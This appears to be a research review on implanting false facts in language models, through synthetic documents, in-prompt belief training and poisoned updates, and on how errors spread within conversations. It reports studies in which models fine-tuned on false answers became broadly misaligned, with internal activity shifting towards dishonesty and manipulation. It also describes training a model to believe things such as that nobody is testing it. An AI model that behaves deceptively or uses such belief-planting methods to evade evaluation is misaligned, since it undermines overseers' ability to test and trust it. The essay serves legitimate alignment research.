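The last column comes from a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false facts and 20 true ones implanted together. The probe was trained specifically to separate false from true, and tested each time on a fact left out of its training. The model may still believe a false fact that this probe can pick out. For example, the synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may respond to traces of that. An ordinary probe, trained only on general knowledge, classed most implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false.

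Two other methods did worse. The best of 20 persuasive prompts asserting the fact led the model to use it in related tasks, but the model often gave it up when challenged. After editing with AlphaEdit, one of the direct editing methods in the previous section, the model seldom used the fact in related tasks. The test was hard for AlphaEdit because it links one subject to one object, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each story into many single-sentence edits.

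### Whether the consequences really follow

The variety of the documents matters more than their number alone. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the original description. Training on paraphrases worked about as well as training on varied documents when the question was directly about the fact, but much worse when it was about a consequence of the fact.

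They take this as a sign that varied documents integrate the fact more deeply into what the model knows. But the model may only be recalling consequences it has read. The description already includes some implications of the fact, and more varied documents are more likely to cover something close to the test question. The model's consistency would then resemble that produced by ChainEdit, which writes each consequence into the weights separately.

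Some answers go well beyond what the documents probably covered. One false story was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related by Fibonacci ratios. When asked to estimate the tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance, the trained model cited the invented research as a reason for growing demand and estimated $66 million. The model edited with AlphaEdit didn't mention the research and estimated $23.4 million. But most of that gap comes from the number of students assumed per programme, which was 68 for the trained model and 25 for the edited one, so it's hard to tell how much the false story contributed.

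The least plausible facts produced a clear case of global incoherence. Under the true law of gravity, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force between them to a quarter. Under an inverse-cube law, the force would fall to an eighth. After training on the inverse-cube law, the model used it to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to criticise a text that asserted the law, it could identify the law as false.

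Asking the model to find errors implied that there were some, which may have encouraged it to reject the gravity law. But the same request usually didn't lead models to reject more plausible false facts. One model had been taught that Kansas voters narrowly approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022, when 59 percent actually rejected it. When asked to find errors in this account, which it was told came from another model with some false beliefs, it disputed details of a six-week ban but repeated that the amendment had passed. So the request alone doesn't explain why the model rejected the gravity law. The model must also have kept enough of its original physics to recognise the error.

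The two beliefs about gravity are hard to reconcile. Planets would have no stable orbits under an inverse-cube law, so a model that fully accepted it would have to revise most of what it knows about the solar system. Training on documents about the inverse-cube law adds a belief that the model uses for some tasks, while the old belief remains available for others. In Elga and Rayo's terms, these tasks are different rows of the table. When Slocum and colleagues put the true and false descriptions in one context and asked which was correct, models seldom chose the false one if it contradicted basic science or history.

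Models trained to believe a false fact abandoned it much more often when a simulated web search returned the true account than when another model argued with them. This isn't strong evidence that they had retained knowledge of the truth, because the original model, before this training, was just as easily swayed by a search result that supported the falsehood.

### Believing whatever the prompt asserts

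Teaching a model facts with synthetic documents requires writing new documents and training the model again for each new set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed between special markers in its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts and several hundred documents for each. In training, they placed before each document the fact it was based on, between the markers. They then tested the model, a version of Qwen3-8B, on facts it had not been trained on.

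An answer counted as showing belief only if it relied on the fact without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it. On simple questions, 9 percent of the original model's answers showed belief. Training on 100 facts raised this to 65 percent, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86 percent.

The original model used the facts more than its low score suggests. In the harder tests, it often went along with a fact but nearly always said where the fact came from, which counted as a failure. Users would usually want a model to name the source, but Sutradhar and Roger want to remove this habit so they can study how a model behaves when it takes something false for granted, such as that nobody is testing it.

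The trained model did nearly as well as models trained on a single fact when it had to work out consequences or make rough estimates. But it abandoned the fact more often than those models did when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. It also had difficulty with events after the end of its training data, because it had no earlier knowledge of them and so tended to believe the prompt.

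Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using facts without mentioning their source. This raised its scores to the level of single-fact training on some tests. They warn that this trains the model on what they measure, so higher scores may not mean deeper belief. As a separate check, they looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a decoding of the model's internal activity. These words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact. When the trained model processed one, they appeared about as rarely as they did for true facts. This suggests that the trained model wasn't just pretending to believe the false facts, though the check can only detect disbelief that shows up as such words.

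Here the belief depends on the prompt by design. Without a fact in the prompt, the model should answer as it did before this training, because the training included the original model's ordinary answers to such prompts. The same weights can therefore give contradictory answers in two conversations whose prompts contain different facts, with no sign in either answer that it depends on the prompt.

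### Intrusion into unrelated answers

An implanted fact can also appear where it isn't relevant. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false story in which Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results. Such a model may bring up Relyvrio when a user wants help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. Training on thousands of documents in a row about one subject teaches the model that this subject is likely to come up in any text.

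Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced the problem. Starting each synthetic document with the same short marker, which the model reads but isn't trained to produce, reduced it further. The model can then learn that the subject is likely after the marker instead of everywhere. Even with both measures, the models mentioned their implanted subjects somewhat more often than the original model did.

Training on one false fact can also make a model worse at telling real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional items was real. The fictional items included Hogwarts and a made-up substance called orrenite. They then measured how much higher the average probability of "real" was for the real items than for the fictional ones. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of this difference, while the model trained on thousands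 of facts, each stated in the prompt, kept most of it.

Training on a single short text can cause an intrusion. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) showed this in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* by teaching models 1,320 short texts, one at a time. The texts ranged from plain facts to randomly shuffled words, and each contained one of 12 keywords, three each for colours, places, jobs and foods. One text about hurricanes ended by saying that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion.

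While a model trained on ordinary data in batches of eight examples, the odd text took one of the eight places for 20 to 40 batches. Sun and colleagues then gave the model the beginnings of unrelated sentences, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and measured

S = average of P(keyword after training) / P(keyword before training),

taken over all the test sentences with the same theme. If the probability of "vermilion" after the words about sand rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, that sentence contributes 1,000 to the average.

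A ratio like this can be large even when the word remains too rare to notice. A rise from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 is a hundredfold increase. But Sun and colleagues also had the models write continuations, and the keywords did appear more often. After the hurricane text, the model described sand and human skin as vermilion, and wrote that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

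Intrusion was strongest when the model had found the keyword improbable. Before training, Sun and colleagues recorded the probability the model gave the keyword where it appeared in the text. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 tended to spread to other sentences after training, while those above it spread very little. This probability predicted intrusion more reliably than the text's length, its readability or how hard the whole text was for the model to predict. The pattern also held within each keyword's set of 110 texts, which shared the same test sentences, so differences in how rare the keywords were can't explain it.

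When only one batch in 20 contained the odd text, the pattern was already clear after the model had seen the text three times. Intrusion was much weaker in sentences with a different theme, so "vermilion" seldom turned up as the name of a country. The link between a keyword's improbability and its intrusion was also much weaker when Sun and colleagues put the text in the prompt instead of training the model on it.

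Surprising words may spread more because learning them requires a larger change. To bring a keyword's probability to one half, training has to raise its odds about 100,000-fold if it starts at 1 in 100,000, but only ninefold if it starts at 1 in 10. If part of that increase applies to every sentence that calls for a colour, the more surprising word will intrude more. In Google's PaLM-2, texts whose probability changed more during learning did cause more intrusion. Sun and colleagues didn't find this in the Gemma and Llama models they tested, even though surprise predicted intrusion in those models too, and they say the mechanism is still unknown.

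Their first remedy was to make the keyword less surprising without changing what the text claims. For example, one text says that a ripe banana is vermilion, and the rewritten version describes the banana as a bright red-orange before calling it vermilion. On the 48 texts that had caused the most intrusion, such rewriting reduced the score by a median of 75 percent in PaLM-2 and 50 percent in the other two models. Plain rewording helped less, as did adding consequences of the claim to the training text. This is good evidence that surprise itself contributes to intrusion, although the rewritten texts also give the model other words to learn.

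Sun and colleagues discovered the second remedy by accident. They had tried keeping only the largest changes that training makes to the weights, which preserved both the model's memory of the new text and the intrusion. They then did the opposite and discarded the largest 8 percent of the changes. In PaLM-2, this reduced the intrusion score by a median of 96 percent, while the model still remembered the text and predicted Wikipedia articles as well as before. The other two models gave similar results. Nobody has yet explained why the largest changes matter more for intrusion than for memory. The models in these tests were small by current standards, so both remedies need testing on larger ones.

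### Repeating a falsehood

Developers update models by training them on newly collected text, which may repeat the same false claim many times in different forms. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, imitated this with four Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They paired 52 well-known facts with plausible false versions, such as that the tiger, not the cheetah, is the fastest animal. They wrote both versions in styles ranging from social media posts to academic prose, and varied the share of false statements in the training text.

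When 10 percent of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 percent when half were false, and to over 55 percent when 90 percent or more were. The paper's abstract gives the figure of over 55 percent for any share of false statements from half upwards, but the detailed results don't support that. The share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25 to 35 percent throughout, so the false answers mostly replaced right ones. The result with half the statements false is roughly what one would expect from training on contradictory text.

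The taught fact didn't carry over to every question format. One false statement was that hockey players hit a rubber ball instead of a puck. Before training, the model answered "puck" in every format. Afterwards it answered "ball" to direct and true-or-false questions, but when it had to reply with only yes or no, or in a fixed data format, its answers were often rambling or malformed. A test that used only direct questions would have missed these failures.

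Churina and colleagues trained models in English and asked some of the same questions in Russian. The models gave fewer right answers in both languages, but they gave the false answer more often in English and an unclear one more often in Russian. Slocum and colleagues found that their implanted facts carried over fully from English to Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Their main model was ten times the size of the largest Qwen model here, and their documents described a whole world in which the fact was true. Either difference could explain the better transfer, and no experiment has yet separated their effects.

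The training also damaged the small models more generally. Early on, they could justify a false answer, for instance by saying that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons. After about 1,000 training steps, they still gave the false answer, but their justifications had broken down into loops and fragments. Their scores on a test of common sense also fell sharply. Training on true statements caused only a small drop, so the false content probably caused most of the decline. However, the training text contained only statements about these few facts, which is far from a realistic update, since a false claim in ordinary text would appear among a great deal of other material.

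### Effects on general conduct

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on harmful material about one narrow subject could make it behave badly in general. Later studies found the same effect with bad medical advice. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) asked in *Knowingly Wrong* whether harmless false answers, such as wrong sums, can also have this effect.

They measured the share of misaligned answers, meaning replies that show harmful, deceptive or hostile intentions, to questions unrelated to the subject of the training. The questions came from two existing sets, one from Betley and colleagues and one based on work at the UK AI Security Institute. Each set has its own automatic procedure for deciding which answers count as misaligned.

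Villegas-Suarez and colleagues collected wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sport. They had one model rewrite each answer three times to make it more wrong, and another model grade the results. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, one lowest-level answer was Madrid, a middle-level answer was London, and a highest-level answer had the tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The levels are only rough, since London isn't obviously more wrong than Madrid.

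Qwen3.6-27B was fine-tuned separately on each level. In mathematics, misaligned answers to Betley's questions rose from 4 percent at the mildest level to over 60 percent at the most extreme. Misalignment also rose with the level in the other three subjects. In all four, the less the original model believed the answers it was later trained on, the more misaligned it became. The strength of this relationship was above 0.8 on Betley's questions and above 0.7 on the other set, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The fine-tuned models mostly kept their general knowledge and other abilities, so broad damage doesn't easily explain the misalignment.

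Training had also made the models contradict themselves. Their written answers to new questions on the same subject were about as wrong as those in the training data, but when they had to choose from a list, they still gave more probability to the true answer.

A second experiment changed one fact at a time, as an update to a real model might. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 facts that Qwen3.6-27B clearly believed, such as that Britain voted to leave the European Union. They trained one model on each false version and used a probe to measure how much of the original belief remained. They call this the surviving belief in the true fact:

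surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated statements.

A high value means that the probe still scores the truth well above the falsehood. Zero means it scores them equally, and a negative value means it scores the falsehood higher. All the models stated the false fact in their answers, so the answers alone couldn't show which models still represented the truth.

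The models with the most surviving belief gave the most misaligned answers. The correlation was 0.96 on Betley's questions, excluding a false fact about Pluto that did more harm than its surviving belief would predict, and 0.77 on the other question set. With so few facts, the true value for the second set could be from about 0.3 to 0.9 by the usual calculation.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also taught each false fact in two ways. In one, they instructed a model to answer questions about the subject incorrectly, using the false claim, and never to admit that it was false. In the other, they gave the model a coherent story about a world where the claim was true and told the model that it knew this. They then fine-tuned on the questions and answers without the instructions. The story did less harm on 11 of the 12 facts. For the remaining fact, about mitochondria, the two methods did equal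 harm on one question set, and the story did less on the other. With the story, surviving belief usually ended below zero, meaning that the model had largely accepted the false fact.

### Whether internal conflict is the cause

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that misalignment comes from internal conflict, when a model asserts something it still represents as false. This is plausible because a model that learns to say what it disbelieves may be learning to deceive, rather than just learning a fact. After training on the more extreme wrong answers, the models' internal activity did shift towards patterns associated with dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulation, even on neutral questions.

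The evidence so far is mostly correlational. Answers that are more wrong are also stranger, and overriding a firmly held fact may take larger changes to the model. Those changes could affect its behaviour whether or not any conflict remained afterwards, much as surprising keywords spread further in the experiments of Sun and colleagues. For the two facts checked for such effects, knowledge scores stayed level, but the models trained on the false versions scored 5 to 8 points lower on following instructions than those trained on the true ones.

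The comparison of the two ways of teaching the fact is stronger, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues deliberately varied the method. But this changed more than belief. One set of answers came from a model instructed to mislead, and traces of the instruction may have remained in their wording after it was removed. Even among models with the same surviving belief, those trained on the instructed answers were more misaligned, so surviving belief can't be the whole explanation.

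The probe results also differ between the two experiments. In the first, the trained answers became harder for the probe to distinguish from the truth as they became more wrong, even as misalignment rose. The conflict appears in that experiment only when the probe results and the model's written answers are compared with its multiple-choice answers. In the second, the probe showed a wider gap between truth and falsehood in more misaligned models. "Internal conflict" therefore isn't a single quantity that predicts misalignment in both experiments.

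A better test would keep the training answers identical and change only whether the model believes them. For example, researchers could use synthetic documents to implant the false fact in one copy of a model, then train that copy and an untouched one on the same answers. If conflict is the cause, the first copy should become less misaligned than the second. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not use synthetic documents, so it is also unknown whether implanting facts that way causes misalignment by itself.

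An experiment by Slocum and colleagues suggests that a model can learn to assert a falsehood without carrying it into other conversations. They trained a model on chats that began with an instruction to pretend that a false fact was true. When they tested the model without the instruction, it no longer asserted the fact. Labelling documents as false had much less effect, and only for the least plausible facts. An instruction to pretend may give the model a reason for the false answers that doesn't apply elsewhere. Researchers have used similar instructions to reduce misalignment from harmful training data, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues have not tested whether such instructions work for harmless falsehoods.

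## How an error spreads within a conversation

Fine-tuning spreads a false fact by changing a model's weights, but an error can also spread within one conversation without changing them. The model's earlier output becomes part of its context, and each new sentence tends to fit that context. If the context contains a mistake, the model may generate claims that it contradicts in a separate conversation.

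### From a guess to a commitment

Each token a model writes joins the context and affects the probabilities of all later tokens. Given the question, the probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Suppose a user asks whether 9,677 is prime, and the model assigns a probability of 55 percent to "No" and 45 percent to "Yes". If it writes "No", the text records the choice but not how close the probabilities were. The model usually goes on to explain such an answer, and to explain why a number isn't prime, it has to name a factor.

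Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) report an example of this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677. The product is 9,685, and when they asked GPT-4 separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, it correctly answered that it is not.

The researchers wrote 500 questions of each of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began with yes or no more than 95 percent of the time. ChatGPT was right on 39.9 percent of the questions and GPT-4 on 16.6 percent. The researchers then took the false claims from the models' explanations and asked each model about its own in new conversations. ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of them, and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent.

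A general tendency to answer no doesn't easily explain the result. It would help a model do well on this check, because all the claims were false, but the same models often wrongly answered yes to the questions about senators and flights.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the first mistake to the model answering before it reasons. A transformer does a limited amount of computation before each token, and checking for factors or tracing a route takes many sequential steps, so a model that starts with yes or no has to guess. With "Let's think step by step" added to the question, the models got every senator question right, and their error rates fell to at most 10 percent for primes and 30 percent for flights. In about 95 percent of GPT-4's remaining errors, its reasoning contained a false step that it could identify as false when asked about it separately.

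These statements contradict each other, but the probabilities behind them may still be consistent. Suppose the model gives a 55 percent chance that 9,677 isn't prime and a 5 percent chance that 13 divides it. If the number isn't prime, the chance that 13 divides it rises to 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent. The model can coherently think that the number probably isn't prime while doubting each possible factor. The contradiction arises when it states that guess as a fact and then has to name a specific factor, even one it considers unlikely.

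### Whether the model knew better

Later errors can also follow a first error that the model could not have avoided. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, asked three models obscure factual questions and collected 111 answers in which a model built at least one further claim on a wrong fact. When they replaced the wrong fact with the right one and had the model continue from there, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5 to 48.1 percent.

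Replacing the original error with a different wrong fact worked about as well as replacing it with the right one. On the 97 answers where the model continued in both conditions, later errors appeared in 45 percent after the right fact and 39 percent after the new wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Sadi and colleagues asked for the original fact by itself, the models got it right in only 2 of 111 cases. This is consistent with the findings of Zhang and colleagues, who tested whether models could reject the later claims, not whether they knew the first answer.

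The fall from 92.5 percent probably overstates the first error's effect. Sadi and colleagues selected answers in which the model had already built further claims on a mistake, so almost any change that made it write a new continuation should have produced fewer errors. They could have measured that reduction by rewording the original wrong fact without correcting it.

A model's design also affects how far the context overrides its stored knowledge. Sadi and colleagues compared Pythia, a family of transformers, with Mamba, a family that compresses earlier text into a running summary. Both were trained on the same text. The researchers planted false statements, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, among 30 true ones. On facts stored in both 2.8-billion-weight models, Pythia repeated the falsehood in 264 of 279 cases and Mamba in 210. However, the prompt asked for answers based only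 on the text, so the models were partly following instructions when they repeated the falsehood.

### Unsupported claims in long answers

Chakrabarti's *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measured how errors build up in ordinary long answers, such as short biographies. It tested models from three families, all answering without written reasoning. The most detailed results are for Alibaba's Qwen3, in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Anthropic's Claude split each answer into single factual claims, searched the web for evidence and labelled each claim supported or unsupported. For WildHallucinations, one of the three sets of questions, Claude used a fixed collection of web pages instead of searching.

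No person has checked a sample of these labels. A detail labeled "unsupported" could also be true but too obscure to turn up in a web search.

To estimate how support changes through an answer, Chakrabarti fitted the model

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × position + u,

where p is the probability that a claim is supported, position runs from 0 at the start of the answer to 1 at the end, and u allows some answers to be better than others throughout. The paper reports the unsupported rate at the start and its relative rise by the end. Multiplying the starting rate by one plus the rise gives the rate at the end, which the table adds for two sets of questions.

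| Qwen3 size | Biographies: start | Relative rise | End | LongFact++: start | Relative rise | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 97.0% | 1.6% | 98.6% | 63.0% | 13.9% | 71.8% |
| 1.7B | 90.1% | 5.8% | 95.3% | 38.3% | 48.5% | 56.9% |
| 4B | 66.5% | 38.7% | 92.2% | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49.4% |
| 8B | 42.4% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 21.2% | 96.6% | 41.7% |
| 14B | 15.8% | 127.2% | 35.9% | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34.1% |
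| 32B | 13.8% | 229.6% | 45.5% | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28.1% |

### Whether larger models are less reliable

On both sets of questions, the largest model makes far fewer unsupported claims at the end of its answers than the smallest does. Over whole biographies, the share of supported claims rises from 8.7 percent for the smallest model to 65.1 percent for the largest. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, and the relative rise in unsupported claims does grow enormously with model size. But a reader who wants true statements is still better off with the larger model, at the end of an answer as well as at the start.

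The relative rise is also limited by the starting rate. If 97 percent of a model's claims are unsupported at the start, that rate can rise by at most 3.1 percent before reaching 100 percent, whereas odds have no upper limit. From the start of a biography to the end, the odds that a claim is unsupported rise by a factor of about 2.1 for the smallest model, 5.9 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 5.2 for the largest. So the decline is steeper in larger models than in the smallest, but it doesn't keep getting steeper with size.

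Two results are less favourable to large models. The 32-billion-parameter model is less accurate at the end of its biographies than the 14-billion one, though the estimates are rough because there were only 64 subjects. On WildHallucinations, whose subjects come from real conversations with chatbots, the implied rate at the end falls only from 91.9 percent for the smallest model to 85.4 percent for the largest. A large model's good opening is therefore a poor guide to how accurate the rest of its answer will be.

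Chakrabarti also measured how often one unsupported claim immediately follows another. The table covers only answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims, so it leaves out subjects the model knew nothing about.

| Qwen3 size | Unsupported, after a supported claim | Unsupported, after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
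| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

The ratio rises steadily with model size, and Chakrabarti takes this as evidence that errors compound more in larger models. But from 1.7 billion weights upwards, the difference between the two error rates hardly changes. The ratio keeps rising because larger models make fewer errors after a supported claim, which lowers its denominator.

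### Whether one false claim causes the next

Neighbouring claims usually concern the same part of a subject. If a model knows a scientist's career well but their childhood badly, its errors will cluster even when none of them causes another.

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an early error causes later ones. They had GPT-4o write a biography, made the first sentence false, for instance by changing a birth date, and had the model continue. In the rest of the biography, 91.2 percent of the facts were correct, compared with 90.8 percent after the original sentence. Longer biographies were still less accurate, with 94.5 percent of facts correct at about 100 words and 90.5 percent at about 500.

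They think the model was running out of facts it had learned well. When they asked for 400 words on one part of a person's life, accuracy was 2 to 3 points lower than when they asked for 200 words on each of two parts. This could explain much of the rise that Chakrabarti found. But a wrong birth date is a mild test of how errors spread, because little else in a biography depends on it. A false claim that someone was a surgeon would give the model much more to elaborate on.

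Chakrabarti tried to show causation by changing how a model chooses its tokens. A larger model reads along and gives its own probability for each candidate token x. The gap between the two models is

δ(x) = log p(x) − log p′(x),

where p is the writing model's probability and p′ the larger model's. If they give a word 0.4 and 0.1, the gap is log 4, or about 1.4. When the writing model gives unusually little probability to the larger model's favourite token, a program adjusts the next few choices. It makes tokens with an unusually large or small gap less likely, which reduces the variance of δ while keeping its average the same.

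This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74 percent across six models from three families. For Qwen3 8B, the rate fell from 34.6 to 12.8 percent. In the four Qwen3 and OLMo models, increasing the variance gave little or no benefit, so their improvement didn't come from merely disturbing the text.

The figures are probably too optimistic, since Chakrabarti picked the best of several settings for each model after seeing the results, and the Qwen3 and OLMo tests began from only about 20 answers each. The larger model's knowledge may also contribute, because the program uses that model's evaluation of every candidate token. The program acts throughout the answer, so it may prevent each new error directly instead of stopping one error from causing the next.

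A narrower version acted only between one unsupported claim and the next, and prevented the second in 21 to 60 percent of cases. But Chakrabarti chose pairs in which both claims were unsupported. In Qwen3 8B's mixed answers, half of the claims that follow an unsupported one are supported, so simply having the model write the second claim again would have removed some of these errors. The experiment has no comparison that shows how many.

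The clearest causal evidence comes from an arithmetic task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn the user named a word, and the model added that word's number to a running total. Sinha, Arun and colleagues then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100.

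A turn counted as correct if the model added properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the models weren't just carrying an old mistake forward. An earlier slip in addition doesn't logically require a new one either. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes likely. Larger models were no less affected than smaller ones, but models that used written reasoning were not affected.

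Errors have more chances to spread when an agent researches a topic over many steps. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) links later errors to earlier ones that seem to support them. In the systems from Google and OpenAI, more than 57 percent of the errors that started such a chain came in the first third of the work. This is weak evidence that early mistakes are especially harmful, because if two errors fall at random times, the earlier one lands in the first third about 56 percent (5/9) of the time.

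### A secret the context does not contain

If earlier text makes a model stick to its mistakes, it also makes the model stick to its decisions, and a decision the model never writes down may not last. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed this with a guessing game in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. They told a model to secretly pick one of ten numbers or ten named things, and another model then asked it yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had picked, so the question didn't affect the real game.

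The answer changed at least once in nearly every game. GPT-4o gave a different number after 43 percent of turns, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so after every turn. Yet neither model openly contradicted itself in the number game. A switch from 12 to 37 can go unnoticed by the guesser because both numbers fit an earlier answer that the number is below 50.

A model told to pick an item may never make a lasting choice, so "changing its mind" may be the wrong description. The context includes the instruction to pick but no record of which item was picked. When asked to reveal the item, the model works out one that fits the answers so far, and it can arrive at a different one if asked later in the conversation. The choice stayed stable when Luo and colleagues put it in the context. Written reasoning reduced drift for some models and increased it for others. A model can consult a note of its choice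 only if the note stays in the context.

Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights to keep its probabilities for the ten numbers close to their starting values. Its pick then changed on 14 percent of turns, down from 37 percent, but it still contradicted itself in every game. When they instead fine-tuned it to name the right item, open contradictions fell to 14 percent of games, but its pick still changed on 32 percent of turns. Keeping a secret choice steady and giving consistent answers are evidently separate skills.

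Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, also avoid questions with one right answer. Every option in their multiple-choice questions is correct, so a model can't look consistent just because it is good at solving problems. They check whether the model's belief stays consistent after the context grows. Larger size alone didn't improve consistency, but further training on code and mathematics did. The models with this training also made more logical errors, so one kind of consistency again improved without the other.

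### Beliefs that shift with reading and debate

Long conversations can also change opinions that a model states quite firmly at the start. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. They also gave models tasks in which an action, such as choosing a vegan restaurant, implied a position.

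| Model | Stated belief, after debate | Action, after debate | Stated belief, after reading | Action, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |

In debates about moral dilemmas and requests that a model might refuse as unsafe, GPT-5 changed its stated position 72.7 percent of the time when another model used relevant facts to persuade it. Random answers can't explain this, because choosing randomly between two options would change the position only about half the time. They could explain part of the smaller changes after models read political texts of up to 80,000 words, since repeating a question can change the answer by itself.

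Stated beliefs changed mostly in the first few rounds of persuasion, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A model can therefore state a new opinion but still act on the old one for a while.

To find out which parts of a text cause the change, Geng and colleagues also blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question. After reading conservative texts with these sentences removed, Grok 4 still changed its position in 83 to 90 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent for the full texts. They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than its specific information. But this test used only ten topics and three conservative texts, and a long book can repeat its main argument in far more than 200 sentences.

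### Justified updating and drift

A model that changes its position during a conversation may be reasoning well. If a user pastes in a new trial result for a drug, the model should change its estimate of whether the drug works, so its answer should differ from the one it gives in a conversation without that result. *BeliefShift* (2026) distinguishes revision based on new evidence from drift, in which a belief changes without any new information. An argument in a debate can cause either one, because it may raise a real consideration or only repeat a claim more forcefully.

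Probability theory offers a test that doesn't require judging the arguments. Before seeing some evidence, a coherent believer's average expected belief afterwards must equal its present belief:

E[p after] = p before.

If you expect a book to raise your belief from 0.3 to 0.4 on average, you already have reason to raise it to 0.4. Likewise, if you know the author's politics, you should expect good arguments for that side and move towards it only if they are better than you expected. Geng and colleagues found that reading generally moved models towards the politics of the text, whether conservative or progressive. Such predictable movement is hard to justify as learning from evidence. This standard applies only loosely here, though, because support for a policy depends partly on values and is not a probability that something is true.

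The test applies more directly when the only new text is the model's own answer. Suppose a model believes something to degree 0.6, so it writes "yes" 60 percent of the time. If reading its own "yes" raises the belief to 0.8 and reading its own "no" lowers it to 0.5, the average belief afterwards is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. The belief has drifted upwards although the model has learned nothing about the world. *From Drift to Coherence* describes an experiment in which a model repeatedly answers the same multiple-choice question with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities drift at first and then settle. The settled probabilities are more coherent by this test, but they are based on no more evidence than the first answer was.

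## Learning from many separate documents

Many of a model's contradictions exist before any conversation begins, because its weights come from training on millions of separate documents. Training can make a model coherent within one context but incoherent across contexts, because the documents' authors may disagree and because related facts may appear in different documents, never side by side.

### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

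In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) uses a toy encyclopedia to illustrate disagreement. A third of its authors believe every statement on a list A, such as that elephants are not small. Another third believe a different list, B. The rest believe both lists, even where the lists contradict each other. One author writes each article by joining ten statements they believe, and the articles are unsigned.

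Andreas generated 10,000 of these articles and trained a small network on them. Of the articles the network then wrote, 31 percent were consistent with an author who believes A, 33 percent with one who believes B, and 36 percent only with one who believes both. The network reproduced the mixture of authors quite closely, although its training text did not identify them.

To predict the next statement well, a model has to guess who is writing. Suppose the two lists are equally long and have no statements in common, and that authors choose statements at random. The first statement is equally likely to come from either list. If it comes from A, the author can't be a believer in B alone, and a believer in A alone is twice as likely to have written it as someone who draws on both lists. There is then a 1/3 chance that the author believes both, and a 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 chance that the next statement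 comes from B. After k statements from A and none from B, that chance is

1 / (2(2ᵏ + 1)),

which is about 1.5 percent when k is 5. An ideal predictor will therefore almost never switch to list B halfway through such an article, but it is as likely to open the next article with B as with A.

Andreas found this guess about the author inside the network. A simple classifier that read the network's internal activity at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy. If each statement is a single token, that is about as accurate as possible, because one in 16 authors who believe both lists will happen to draw their first five statements from the same list and will look like authors who believe only that list. Andreas could also change which type of author the network imitated. When the network started from the average activity for A articles, it wrote like a believer in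 A 89 percent of the time and like a believer in both lists otherwise.

On this account, two contradictory answers in different contexts can both be correct predictions, because they predict what different writers would say. Andreas therefore attributes beliefs only to the simulated authors, whereas Hase and colleagues attribute them to the model as a whole.

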